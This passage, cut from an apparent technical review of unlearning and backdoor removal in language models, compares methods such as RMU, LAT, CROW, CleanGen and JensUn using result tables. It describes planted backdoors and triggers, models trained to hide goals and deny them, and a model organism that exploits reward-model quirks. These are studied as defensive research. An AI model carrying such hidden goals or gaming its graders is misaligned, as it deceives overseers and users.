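In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured damage to knowledge at different distances from the target and tried to predict it in advance. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They then used gradient ascent, NPO and a self-distillation method called UNDIAL to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct forget each set.

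Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity to 5.2 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same subject, and 2.4 times on passages about other subjects. A model can assign a text lower probability and still answer questions about its facts correctly, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | Correct before | Correct after |
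|---|---|---|
| Forgotten passages | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Other passages, same subject | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on the same subject and about 3 points on other subjects. This small difference suggests that most of the loss on nearby passages came from general damage to the model, not entanglement with the target. But gradient ascent without a retention term is unusually harsh. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forgotten passages by only 5% to 65%, so they changed the model less but also removed less.

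To compare damage with removal, Su and colleagues use the ratio:

ρ = log(perplexity after / before, on other text) / log(perplexity after / before, on forget text)

A ratio ρ of 0 means that removal did not affect the other text, and a ratio of 1 means that it affected both equally. For the Llama averages, ρ is log 3.8 / log 5.2, or about 0.81, for text on the same subject and about 0.54 for text on other subjects.

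The researchers trained regression models to predict ρ from 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length, variety and distance apart, without running the removal. Distance was the strongest single predictor, and sets farther apart suffered less damage. When they left out one subject at a time and predicted its results from the rest, the best regressions explained 53% to 87% of the variation, depending on the model and method.

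A developer choosing between forget sets mainly needs to rank them by risk, and the evidence on ranking is inconsistent. Su and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across the two models, but they also report 0.59 for Llama on what appears to be the same test and don't explain the difference. They didn't test any latent-space methods, and they warn that RMU may behave differently.

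### The same question, near and far from the forgotten topic

The text around a harmless question can also bring it close to a removed topic. To test this, *RA²* removes hazardous biology and cyber knowledge from models, then asks them the same question with and without hazardous context.

In one example, Zephyr-7B was asked "What pigment gives plants their green color?" It correctly answered "chlorophyll" both after RMU and after RMU-LAT, the version with a latent adversary. The researchers then added a note before the question saying that the prompt appeared in a biosecurity risk review and didn't call for operational instructions. With the note, the RMU model wrote "This is a saaaa", and the RMU-LAT model wrote a string of short words and slashes.

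Neither model had lost its knowledge of chlorophyll. The note probably contains enough vocabulary from subjects like pathogens to push the activations toward RMU's random target. The activations of later tokens depend on those of earlier ones, so the disruption can spread from the note to the question.

*RA²* measures the problem more widely by changing MMLU questions in three ways that leave the right answer unchanged:

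- Replacing a wrong option with a hazardous term, such as offering SARS-CoV-2 as the definition of a keloid, a type of scar.
- Adding the label "biosecurity risk" before a question on another subject, such as accounting.
- Putting a hazardous biology question and its answer before the MMLU question.

The table gives averages over ten runs. The rows labeled RA² are for the paper's own method.

| Model and treatment | Hazardous biology | Ordinary MMLU | With hazardous option | With hazardous label | After hazardous question |
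|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 55.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 52.6% | 50.2% | 29.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU-LAT | 30.6% | 57.5% | 46.7% | 42.3% | 24.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 56.7% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 64.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 36.3% | 57.3% | 54.5% | 43.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU-LAT | 31.9% | 58.6% | 54.7% | 48.4% | 46.9% |
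| Qwen3-8B, RA² | 31.0% | 66.6% | 66.0% | 53.1% | 50.6% |

RMU-LAT lowered Zephyr's score on ordinary MMLU by less than one point. But when the MMLU questions followed a hazardous question, the same model scored no better than guessing. The hazardous question lowered the original model's score by only about two points, so it can't fully explain the drop.

In Zephyr, RMU-LAT scored higher than RMU on MMLU but worse on all three nearby tests, so someone choosing by MMLU would have picked the method that did more nearby damage. In Qwen, RMU-LAT did slightly better than RMU on all three, so a latent adversary doesn't always increase nearby damage. Both methods also lowered Qwen's ordinary MMLU score by 14 points or more, so someone checking only that score would still have seen a sign of damage.

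Seven of the eight standard deviations reported for RMU-LAT on Zephyr are identical to those of another method, which looks like a copying mistake and needs checking. Even if they are wrong, a 33-point gap between scores on ordinary MMLU and on MMLU questions asked after a hazardous question is unlikely to be noise.

Models trained with RMU behave much like models with a backdoor. They answer normally until certain words appear, and then produce nonsense. Using RMU to remove a planted behavior could therefore accidentally create a new trigger that makes the model fail.

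### Does real removal require some nearby loss?

Damage to nearby knowledge may sometimes be useful. Suppose training removes the fact that a patient called John has diabetes, but leaves the facts that John takes insulin and that insulin treats diabetes. Wang and colleagues point out that the model could still infer the diagnosis.

They tested this idea with 12 invented people. Each had ten private facts, and each private fact had a related fact from which the model could infer it. They trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat:

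- One learned the private and related facts, then went through gradient ascent on the private facts only.
- One learned only the private facts, then went through gradient ascent on them.
- One learned both kinds of fact, then went through gradient ascent on both.

The first version remembered the private facts better than the other two. This fits the idea that the model reconstructs what it has forgotten, but there are simpler explanations. The first version was trained on most of the information in two forms, so it may have learned the private facts more firmly than the second. The third underwent gradient ascent on twice as many answers, which could have removed more of the private facts even without any reconstruction. Replacing the related facts with an equal number of unrelated facts about the same people would help separate these explanations.

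Wang and colleagues' method, UIPE, tries to remove related facts without a list of them. If *v* is the total change that unlearning made to the weights, UIPE extends it:

new weights = original weights + (1 + α) × *v*

This relies on related facts having gradients similar to the target's. If the cosine between *v* and a related fact's gradient is 0.5, the original change moves the weights 0.5‖*v*‖ along that gradient. Setting α to 0.4 increases this to 0.7‖*v*‖.

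But a harmless fact can have the same cosine as a similar fact that gives away the target. If the gradient for "insulin treats diabetes" does, UIPE pushes just as hard against that fact. In the experiment with invented people, UIPE removed more of the private and related facts and made the model slightly less useful. On TOFU, it improved the balance between forgetting and usefulness in most cases, but helped less when the forget set was larger.

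If a model forgets that John takes insulin, it can no longer infer his diagnosis, and it doesn't have to lose any medical knowledge. Hazardous biology is harder because the other facts a model could use to infer what was removed may be textbook facts that doctors and students need.

Results from Ko and colleagues also suggest that eliminating the last harmful answers can reduce performance on nearby harmless questions. After 600 steps of LLMU, the model still gave harmful answers to 2 of the 50 forget prompts and scored 7.0 on nearby questions. After 740 steps, it gave no harmful answers to those prompts, but its score on nearby questions had fallen to 3.4. Real removal may have required this loss, or gradient ascent may have become unstable.

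The best guide to how much loss is necessary would be a model that had never learned the hazardous material. For the Deep Ignorance project, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained such a model by filtering hazardous biology out of its training text, and also trained a counterpart on unfiltered text. *RA²* plots both models' answer probabilities on 3,000 harmless questions that follow hazardous ones, and uses the area around them as its reference for normal answers. The plot can distort distances, so this is weak evidence. Still, there is no obvious reason lacking hazardous knowledge should make a model worse at accounting or algebra.

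### Confining the edit

One way to protect harmless knowledge is to change activations only in directions that retained text hardly uses. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* does this by inserting a matrix into selected layers. The matrix initially leaves activations unchanged. The method then collects the activations of the retained text in a matrix *H* and finds the directions in which they have little or no component. If *E* is an edit that acts only on those directions, then:

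‖*EH*‖ ≤ √γ × ‖*E*‖

Here γ is the cutoff for how much the retained text may use a direction. A lower cutoff protects the retained text more but leaves fewer directions for the edit. If the forget text has no component in the remaining directions, the edit can't affect it.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and retained text uses only the first, so the edit acts only on the second. A forget activation of (0.8, 0.6) has a second component of 0.6. A harmless neighbor at (0.6, 0.8) has a second component of 0.8, so the same edit moves it a third farther than the target. The bound does not protect this neighbor unless the researchers include it, or something very similar, in the retain set.

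*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* therefore retains both general text and text close to the target. For example, it uses harmless academic writing when removing hazardous knowledge, and text about other invented authors on TOFU. Li and colleagues had found that training on retained text too similar to the forget set made the model relearn the forgotten material. Here, the main version of the method uses the retained text to determine which directions it may edit and doesn't train the model on it, so it may avoid this problem.

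*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports much better removal than existing methods on TOFU and on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, while preserving general ability. The method's developers ran these tests themselves, and neither benchmark includes harmless questions placed after hazardous ones, the case where RMU did worst. The method inserts matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who can remove the matrices can restore the original model.

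The method in *RA²* instead controls where the forget text's activations end up. It selects 5,000 varied activations from WikiText and pulls each forget token toward the nearest few. For a forget activation *u*, the removal loss is:

Σ *w*ⱼ × (1 − cos(*u*, *r*ⱼ))

The *r*ⱼ are the nearest retained activations, and the weights *w*ⱼ add up to 1, with closer activations weighted more. A retention term keeps the retained text's activations at a later layer near their original values. The hope is that later layers can still use an activation that resembles one from ordinary text.

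With this method, Zephyr scored 42.2% on MMLU after a hazardous question, compared with 29.5% with RMU. This is a large improvement, but the score is still almost 14 points below the original model's.

The best evidence that direction matters comes from a test that reversed the pull, so that training pushed the forget tokens away from the same retained activations. Accuracy on hazardous biology was 29.5%, almost the same as the 29.3% with the normal pull, and ordinary MMLU was slightly higher, at 57.1% instead of 56.6%. But accuracy after a hazardous question was only 24.0%, compared with 43.0% with the normal pull. The usual tests of removal and general ability would not have shown that the normal pull was better.

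The treated model still shows some damage. After a biosecurity note, it correctly answered that red blood cells carry oxygen, but then wrote that they "containtain hemoglobin, a proteintein". The method also had no clear advantage at removing book passages from a Llama-2-7B model. It scored 55.4 for retained knowledge, while RMU-LAT scored 56.8.

### What counts as a neighbor of a planted behavior?

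A backdoor that makes a model insult the user after the word "BadMagic" is related to little else the model knows. No useful knowledge depends on that word, and no other knowledge would help the model reconstruct the behavior, so there is little reason to remove related knowledge along with the backdoor. By contrast, a backdoor that writes insecure code is closely related to secure coding, which uses the same languages and libraries. For the model with the hidden animal-welfare goal, related knowledge would include what it needs to answer ordinary questions about farming and food.

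Planted behaviors may be easier to separate from useful knowledge than hazardous biology is, because researchers usually add them by fine-tuning after the main training. A model learns biology during the main training, from text that mixes dangerous and harmless facts. TOFU is the closer comparison in this respect, since its facts also enter the model through fine-tuning.

Harmless prompts can also resemble a trigger. If the trigger is "Current year: 2027", many harmless prompts will mention that year or another one. One could use the approach in *RA²* to test for damage on such prompts by asking the treated model the same coding question with the trigger, with a similar sentence about the date, and with neither. If the model gave useless answers to the first two versions, removal would have replaced the backdoor with a failure that affects more prompts.

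When a defender doesn't know the trigger and trains on substitute text instead, the knowledge most at risk is whatever is close to that text. For example, latent adversarial training on general harmful requests might weaken harmless knowledge of chemistry or security, even if the backdoor had nothing to do with either. The RMU-LAT results are only weak evidence of this risk, because the version of latent adversarial training that Sheshadri and colleagues used on backdoors trains the model toward a good answer, and RMU does not.

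## Does removal cost more when the planted behavior is bound up with useful skills?

It could, because the training that plants a behavior may also teach the model something useful, which removing the behavior may undo. The most direct experiment on this found large losses after removal, but entanglement between the backdoor and useful skills explains them poorly.

Suppose planting changes the weights by *d*, which gives the backdoor a strength of *d*·*b* and improves a useful skill by *d*·*s*, where *b* and *s* are directions of length 1. If *d* is (2, 1), *b* is (1, 0) and *s* is (0.6, 0.8), the backdoor's strength is 2 and the skill improves by 2. Deleting the part of *d* along *b* leaves (0, 1), which reduces the backdoor's strength to 0 but also reduces the skill's improvement to 0.8. If *s* were at right angles to *b*, the deletion would not reduce the improvement.

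This kind of loss has a limit, because undoing the planting completely would only return the model to where it started.

### Scoring attacks by the cost of removal

An attacker who publishes a backdoored model would like removing the backdoor to ruin the model, because users might then tolerate the backdoor. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) call this damage "costliness" and measure it by how far the treated model's MMLU score falls below that of a model with no backdoor. They planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat that bias its answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI.

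They compared five attacks. CBA spreads several trigger words across a prompt and works only when all of them appear. EmbedX ties ordinary words to a single learned embedding. In the other three attacks, any prompt about a chosen topic triggers the bias. VPI fine-tunes the model on biased answers from GPT-4. The last two train it on answers from Llama itself, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO).

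The table shows results for the backdoors that make the model more negative, averaged over the three topics and four proportions of poisoned data. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 10. The clean model scored 1.3 for negativity and 46% on MMLU. CleanGen is a defense that filters the model's output as the model writes.

| Attack | Negativity before | Negativity after CROW | MMLU before | MMLU after CROW | MMLU with CleanGen |
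|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 2.1 | 1.5 | 44% | 40% | 46% |
| EmbedX | 2.2 | 1.9 | 43% | 38% | 45% |
| VPI | 3.7 | 3.9 | 46% | 40% | 46% |
| SFT | 2.1 | 1.2 | 43% | 32% | 47% |
| DPO | 2.9 | 1.6 | 36% | 29% | 46% |

The last two CleanGen figures are averages of the individual results, which all lie between 44% and 47%. The paper gives both averages as 24%, which must be a mistake.

After CROW, the SFT models kept only about a third of the clean model's score above chance. The VPI models lost six points and stayed as negative as before.

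The DPO average combines gains in some models with losses in others. Planting had already lowered the MMLU scores of three Biden models to between 19% and 23%, which is worse than guessing, and CROW raised them by 3 to 10 points. In the eight DPO models on the other topics, CROW lowered MMLU from about 41% to 29%, about the same loss as in the SFT models.

### Did planting the backdoor create the cost?

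Das and colleagues suggest that SFT and DPO improved the model's general ability while planting the backdoor, and that both changes used some of the same weights. On this account, CROW removes the improvement along with the backdoor when it changes those weights. Their evidence is that some of the backdoored models, when run with CleanGen, scored slightly higher than the clean model. They take this to mean that CleanGen replaced no tokens and that the backdoored models had improved.

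The scores before any defense contradict this. The SFT models averaged 43%, three points below the clean model, and would have stayed there if CleanGen had changed nothing. Losing an improvement also could only bring a model down to the clean model's 46%, not to 32%.

CROW seems to lower MMLU scores by about the same amount whether or not there is a working backdoor to remove. When poisoned examples made up half of the SFT data or less, the backdoor barely took hold, and the models' negativity averaged 1.4, almost the same as the clean model's. CROW still lowered their MMLU scores by 11 points. When all the examples were poisoned, CROW reduced average negativity from 4.2 to 1.1, and MMLU again fell by 11 points.

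The gap between attacks also mostly disappeared in Llama-2-13B-chat. CROW lowered MMLU from 52% to 44% in the CBA models and from 49% to 42% in the SFT models. If SFT generally entangled the backdoor with useful skills, the SFT models should have lost more here too.

A weaker version of the explanation could still be right. Fine-tuning may change weights that the model's existing knowledge depends on, making that knowledge easier for CROW to damage. Testing this would require running CROW on the clean model and on a model fine-tuned in the same way without any biased answers. Das and colleagues report neither test, so CROW might cause some or all of the loss in any Llama-2 model. The attacks also used different training settings and data, so it is hard to attribute a difference between them to the type of backdoor.

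They tried to create entanglement by training the model to give an ordinary answer followed by a biased one. Negative VPI models trained this way averaged 33% on MMLU after CROW, compared with 40% for those trained without the change, although both groups had averaged 46% before treatment. One of the Biden models fell from 46% to 28% while its negativity rose from 4.5 to 6.7. But the same change made almost no difference to the CBA, EmbedX and SFT models, or to VPI models with a positive bias. Combining good and bad answers may make removal more damaging to a model's abilities in some cases, but not reliably.

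### Why filtering the output avoids the loss

CleanGen doesn't change the suspect model's weights, so it can't damage skills stored in them. As the suspect model generates each token, CleanGen compares that model's probability for the token with a second model's. If the suspect model gives "disgraceful" a probability of 60% and the second model gives it 2%, CleanGen replaces the word with the second model's choice. On an ordinary exam question, the two models usually give similar probabilities, so CleanGen replaces few tokens.

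Keeping both models in memory roughly doubles the computing requirements. The backdoor also remains in the weights, so it works again as soon as someone runs the model without the filter.

The MMLU result is less impressive than it looks because the second model was the clean Llama that Das and colleagues started from. A model that the filter keeps pulling back toward its clean original should score about as well as that original, and a defender who has the original could use it instead.

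A more realistic case is a downloaded model with a skill that the second model lacks, such as writing in an unusual programming language. CleanGen might then treat the skill like a backdoor, because the downloaded model would give high probabilities to words that the second model gives low probabilities. MMLU can't detect the loss of a skill it doesn't test. Das and colleagues leave specialized skills to future work.

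### Open-ended behaviors are harder to remove

Some planted behaviors have no fixed wording, which makes them harder to separate from ordinary writing. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted two such behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One makes the model recommend McDonald's when the prompt mentions "fast food", and the other makes it claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. They planted each in five ways, four with handmade triggers and one with a trigger and training data written by an AI agent.

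These are averages over the five versions. GPT-4 graded answers to the first question of each MT-Bench conversation from 1 to 10.

| Defense | ASR, recommendation | MT-Bench | ASR, false claim | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 6.88 | 99.1% | 6.90 |
| SFT | 73.6% | 6.91 | 74.6% | 6.87 |
| Pruning (deleting some weights) | 70.7% | 6.63 | 79.5% | 6.65 |
| CleanGen | 71.8% | 6.88 | 84.7% | 6.90 |
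| CROW | 80.4% | 6.32 | 78.9% | 6.29 |

CROW lowered MT-Bench scores by 8% to 9%, and the model still produced the planted behavior on about four fifths of triggered prompts. SFT removed slightly more of the behavior and had almost no effect on the scores. None of the defenses worked well enough to show how much full removal would reduce performance.

The recommendation figures probably overstate how much of the backdoor survived, since an ordinary model would also name McDonald's in some answers about fast food. The false-claim figures don't have this problem. CleanGen's MT-Bench scores on the false-claim models need checking, because all five match the untreated models' scores to two decimal places.

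Li and colleagues suspect that CROW fails because the triggers and planted answers resemble normal text, so activations don't change abruptly between layers. Consistent with this, CROW did worst on the agent's backdoors, leaving attack success rates of 90% and 93%, compared with averages of 78% and 75% for the handmade ones. But most of the handmade backdoors survived too, so natural-sounding triggers can't be the whole explanation.

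Their third behavior shows that long answers don't always protect a backdoor from removal. They taught Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to review scientific papers, then planted a backdoor that makes it recommend "strong accept" when a particular sentence appears. Further fine-tuning brought the ASR from as high as 56% to zero. Planting the backdoor after the reviewing skill may have made the two easier to separate, or the fixed verdict may have been easy to remove. When the researchers taught both in one round, the ASR stayed below 23%, so there was little backdoor to remove. They report only ASR for the removal test, so we don't know whether the model could still write a good review.

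### What would it cost to remove a hidden goal?

No one seems to have published a measurement of what it costs to remove a hidden goal with LAT, rerouting or unlearning. Developers built the main collections of models with hidden goals for research on detection, and tested ways of finding the goals rather than removing them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such collection, containing 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. They tested how planting affected instruction following in three of the models, which kept 95.4% of the original's performance across four tests. These models also sometimes invented facts or went off topic.

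In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that researchers should check for such damage to a model's abilities whenever they plant a behavior. In their models with demographic biases in medical reasoning, DPO kept the model closer to the original than SFT did. But in the Llama-2-7B models that Das and colleagues trained, DPO lowered MMLU scores more than SFT did, so knowing which method was used does little to predict how much ability a model will lose.

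When a hidden goal has no trigger, the retain set may itself contain the behavior to be removed. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Llama 3.3 70B that secretly tries to get high scores from reward models, which grade answers during training, by exploiting their supposed quirks. For example, it writes that July has 31.0 days and recommends films that nobody asked about. The researchers planted this goal using prompts from UltraChat, which also supplied retain sets for LAT and rerouting.

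With UltraChat as the retain set, a KL penalty would train the model to keep its odd decimals and film recommendations, and rerouting's retention term would preserve the activations that produce them. Training on UltraChat's own answers would avoid this, but that kind of retention term generally worked less well in LAT. The retention terms that best preserve the model's ability could therefore also best preserve its goal.

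Training a model on its own output carries a similar risk. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train models with planted misbehavior to be more consistent, including two that reduce differences between internal representations. Every method made sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) worse more often than better, with improvements in 12% to 42% of runs. Some of the methods usually reduced other planted misbehavior, though.

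Evidence on whether hidden goals can be separated from useful skills is mixed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that in AuditBench models, the change in behavior was concentrated in one dominant direction of the difference between the original and planted weights. That suggests a small edit might remove much of the behavior. But in the reward-pleasing model, Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited the quirks, and in the original Llama the same feature responded to chemistry and machine learning. Suppressing it might therefore damage technical writing, though neither study tested removal.

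He and colleagues again ran the closest experiment to the missing one. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it also began giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. They then tried to suppress this wider misbehavior with general safety data, and measured general ability and whether the misbehavior returned after more training. The model misbehaves without a trigger, so it shares the main difficulty of a hidden goal, but nobody trained it to conceal an objective. As in their cheating experiment, none of the standard treatments they tested acts on activations.

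## How fast does the cost rise as removal becomes more thorough?

In most of the experiments that measured it, performance loss rose slowly at first and then steeply as removal became more thorough. The most detailed sweep of a latent-space method removed historical facts from an ordinary model with three billion parameters. Removing a little over half of the target knowledge lowered the model's MMLU score by one point, and removing most of the rest lowered it by at least nine more. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent sweep for removing a planted behavior with LAT or rerouting.

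### Settings that make removal stronger

Developers can make removal more thorough by allowing larger perturbations in LAT, raising the learning rate, training for more steps, or scaling up the removal loss relative to the retention term. All of these tend to move the model's weights further from their starting values.

A simple approximation shows why a little removal can be almost free. Suppose training moves the weights a distance *s* in some direction. On harmless text, the KL divergence from the original model is zero at the start and can never be negative, so its slope there is also zero. For small *s*:

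KL ≈ ½ × *F* × *s*²

Here *F* measures how sensitive the model's predictions on harmless text are to movement in that direction. If removal grows in proportion to *s*, removing twice as much causes four times the divergence. The measured damage can rise faster than this, because once a model can answer only a tenth of the forbidden questions, there is little left to remove, but moving the weights further continues to do damage.

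No good published curve shows how the cost of LAT rises as removal becomes more thorough. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several perturbation sizes in every experiment and report that the size, the layers and the dataset all mattered. Their main results, however, give one point for each method, so they show the cost of adding LAT but not how that cost grows with perturbation size.

### What LAT added to unlearning in 2024

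Sheshadri and colleagues' unlearning experiments removed knowledge from ordinary models. One removed knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B-chat. The existing method, Who's Harry Potter (WHP), fine-tunes the model on a version of the books with generic names and details. Sheshadri and colleagues added a loss that pushes the model away from the original text (WHP-C), then added LAT, with an adversary that pushes the model back toward that text.

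The researchers measured how familiar the model still seemed with the books, including when they asked in Spanish, used jailbreak prompts, or put a summary or an excerpt in the prompt. Lower familiarity means more thorough removal.

| Llama-2-7B-chat | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| WHP | 46.3% | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
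| WHP-C | 45.6% | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| WHP-C with LAT | 43.9% | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

Averaged over these four tests, WHP reduced familiarity from 0.61 to 0.05 and lowered MMLU by 0.4 points. WHP-C with LAT reduced familiarity to 0.03 and lowered MMLU by 2.8 points. Most of the MMLU loss therefore came with the last small reduction in familiarity. The rows are different methods rather than settings of one method, so this is only a rough guide to how fast MMLU falls as removal becomes more thorough.

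The other experiment removed hazardous biology and cyber knowledge from Zephyr-7B. AGIEval, one of the tests of general ability, uses questions from exams written for people. The last two columns give accuracy on hazardous questions after the researchers tried to restore the knowledge.

| Zephyr-7B | AGIEval | Biology after relearning | Cyber after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no removal or relearning | 39.5% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
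| Gradient ascent | 30.2% | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 32.1% | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 35.8% | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 33.7% | 43.0% | 31.0% |

Adding LAT to RMU lowered AGIEval by another 2.1 points, for a total loss of 5.8 points, or about 15% of the original score. It also lowered MMLU by 1.2 points compared with RMU alone. However, more thorough removal doesn't have to lower general performance further if the original method was a poor one. Adding LAT to gradient ascent raised AGIEval by 1.9 points and reduced accuracy on hazardous biology before relearning from 37.4% to 26.9%.

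### Relearning as a test of removal

A model may fail every question about a subject and still hold most of the knowledge in its weights. One test is to train it briefly and see how quickly the knowledge returns. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples from the forget set, then reported its highest score from three checkpoints. This training raised hazardous-knowledge scores by an average of 15.7 percentage points.

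They summarize the result as the share of the removed knowledge that returned:

share = (score after relearning − score after removal) / (original score − score after removal)

Relearning closed an average of 74.7% of the gap for methods without LAT and 59.9% for methods with it, but the scores for RMU on cyber questions suggest that LAT did not slow relearning. RMU rose from 28.4% to 35.0%, closing 45% of its gap, while RMU with LAT rose from 24.4% to 31.0%, closing 35%. Both regained 6.6 points, and the share was lower with LAT only because LAT had removed more to begin with. On biology, gradient ascent with LAT regained 28.5 points, slightly more than the 25.6 regained by gradient ascent alone.

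LAT still left less knowledge after relearning in every comparison in the table, and that is the measure that matters to a developer worried about misuse. But the relearning attack was weak, using only two examples and 20 steps. A determined attacker would have far more data, and the experiment can't show whether LAT would keep its advantage in that case.

### How steep is RMU's curve?

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) published sweeps for several unlearning methods, including RMU, in *Unlearning That Lasts*. They wrote 100 questions about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, and made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the answers. They also wrote questions about related events that the model should still be able to answer.

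Their measure of removal is unusually strict. They rephrase each forbidden question 15 times and ask each version both alone and after a few harmless questions with answers. The model counts as remembering the fact if any response is correct. In one short training run, RMU's remaining accuracy was 43 points higher by this measure than when each question was asked once, so a curve based on single questions would have greatly understated the cost of thorough removal.

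The table shows the results of raising RMU's learning rate. To measure the win rate, a language model compares the treated model's answers to 100 general instructions with the original model's. A score of 0.5 means the two models' answers are equally good.

| RMU learning rate | Facts remembered | MMLU | Related questions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 59.6% | 52.6% | 0.50 |
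| 0.00001 | 35% | 58.6% | 51.1% | 0.39 |
| 0.00002 | 19% | 56.6% | 51.8% | 0.38 |
| 0.00005 | 16% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 0.36 |
| 0.00007 | 12% | 49.6% | 46.9% | 0.38 |
| 0.0001 | 14% | 44.8% | 41.1% | 0.20 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU removed 41 facts and lost one point on MMLU. Doubling the rate removed 16 more facts and lost another two points. The next increase removed only three more and lost 4.2 points, more than 50 times the loss per fact at the lowest rate. The highest rate did serious damage and removed no more facts than the one before it. The loss grew faster than the square of the number of facts removed, since quadratic growth would have meant losing about two points at 60 facts instead of seven.

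The row for 0.00007 needs checking. Three of its scores are identical to those from a shorter training run on rephrased questions, so the row may come from that run. Leaving it out doesn't change the pattern.

The win rate fell to 0.39 at the gentlest setting, then barely changed until the highest learning rate. With 100 comparisons, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance, but the initial drop is large enough to suggest that RMU made ordinary answers worse well before it lowered MMLU scores much. Singh and colleagues tested the model on the same related questions they used in training, so the damage to other related questions may have been greater.

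The curve also differs between models, so a developer can't rely on a setting that was safe in one model to be safe in another. With the settings used for the three-billion-parameter Llama, RMU left 43% of the facts in Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it left 18%, and accuracy on related questions fell from 80.6% to 32.3%.

### A method with a flatter curve

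These sweeps were run to test JensUn, a method that Singh and colleagues designed. JensUn acts only on output probabilities, so it isn't a latent-space method, but its results show that the cost doesn't have to rise steeply as removal becomes more thorough.

It trains the model to answer "No idea" to the forbidden questions, and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. Both losses use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, this is:

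JSD = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)

The advantage comes at the start of training, when the retention term is still zero and can't resist anything. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to the next word of "No idea". The gradients of the two possible removal losses then have these sizes:

- With KL divergence, 2(1 − *q*).
- With Jensen-Shannon divergence, *q*(1 − *q*) × log((1 + *q*)/*q*).

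If *q* is 1%, the first is 1.98 and the second is about 0.05. Training with KL therefore starts with a large push that nothing opposes. With Jensen-Shannon divergence, the push is small until the model has started to change, and by then the retention term is also active.

The next table shows what happened as Singh and colleagues gave the retention term more weight.

| Method | Retention weight | Facts remembered | MMLU | Win rate |
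|---|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 0.5 | 0% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| JensUn | 1.0 | 1% | 58.2% | 0.50 |
| JensUn | 2.0 | 2% | 59.5% | 0.50 |
| JensUn | 3.0 | 38% | 59.8% | 0.52 |
| JensUn | 5.0 | 48% | 59.8% | 0.52 |
| RMU | 0.5 | 19% | 56.6% | 0.38 |
| RMU | 0.9 | 19% | 56.7% | 0.42 |
| RMU | 1.2 | 25% | 56.1% | 0.44 |

For JensUn, reducing the share of facts remembered from 48% to zero lowered MMLU by 1.2 points and win rate by a few hundredths. Raising the retention weight from 2 to 3 brought back more than a third of the facts, with almost no gain in either score. For RMU, a higher retention weight improved win rate slightly but did not improve MMLU, so it could not undo the damage caused by a high learning rate.

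JensUn does make the model worse on questions near the target. In a separate run with rephrased training questions, accuracy on related questions not used in training fell from 60.1% to 56.0%. When Singh and colleagues asked 4,000 versions of the retain questions, 4.2% of the answers were refusals or broken repetitions. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars.

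This is also a fairly easy task, because the hundred little-known facts have short, definite answers and few other facts depend on them. A hidden goal doesn't come with a list of questions that the model should answer with "No idea", so a developer would have to work out which outputs to replace before applying JensUn to it.

### Can developers make adversarial unlearning more stable?

Adversarial perturbations may contribute to the high cost of thorough removal by making training unstable. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to fix this instability.

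They switch the adversary off for an initial period, while ordinary unlearning makes its largest changes. After that, they use it only when the gradient of the loss is shorter than a threshold, which they take as a sign that training has settled down. They also penalize conflict between the removal and retention losses. If *c* is the cosine between the two gradients, the penalty is:

((1 − *c*)/2)^γ when *c* is negative, and 0 otherwise

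A negative cosine between the gradients means that a small step to lower one loss would raise the other. With γ at 1, the penalty jumps from zero to about half its maximum as soon as the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees.

They tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, by making Llama-2-7B-chat forget 20 of them. The memory score averages four measures, including the overlap between the model's answers and the original ones.

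| Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU | Memory score | Usefulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
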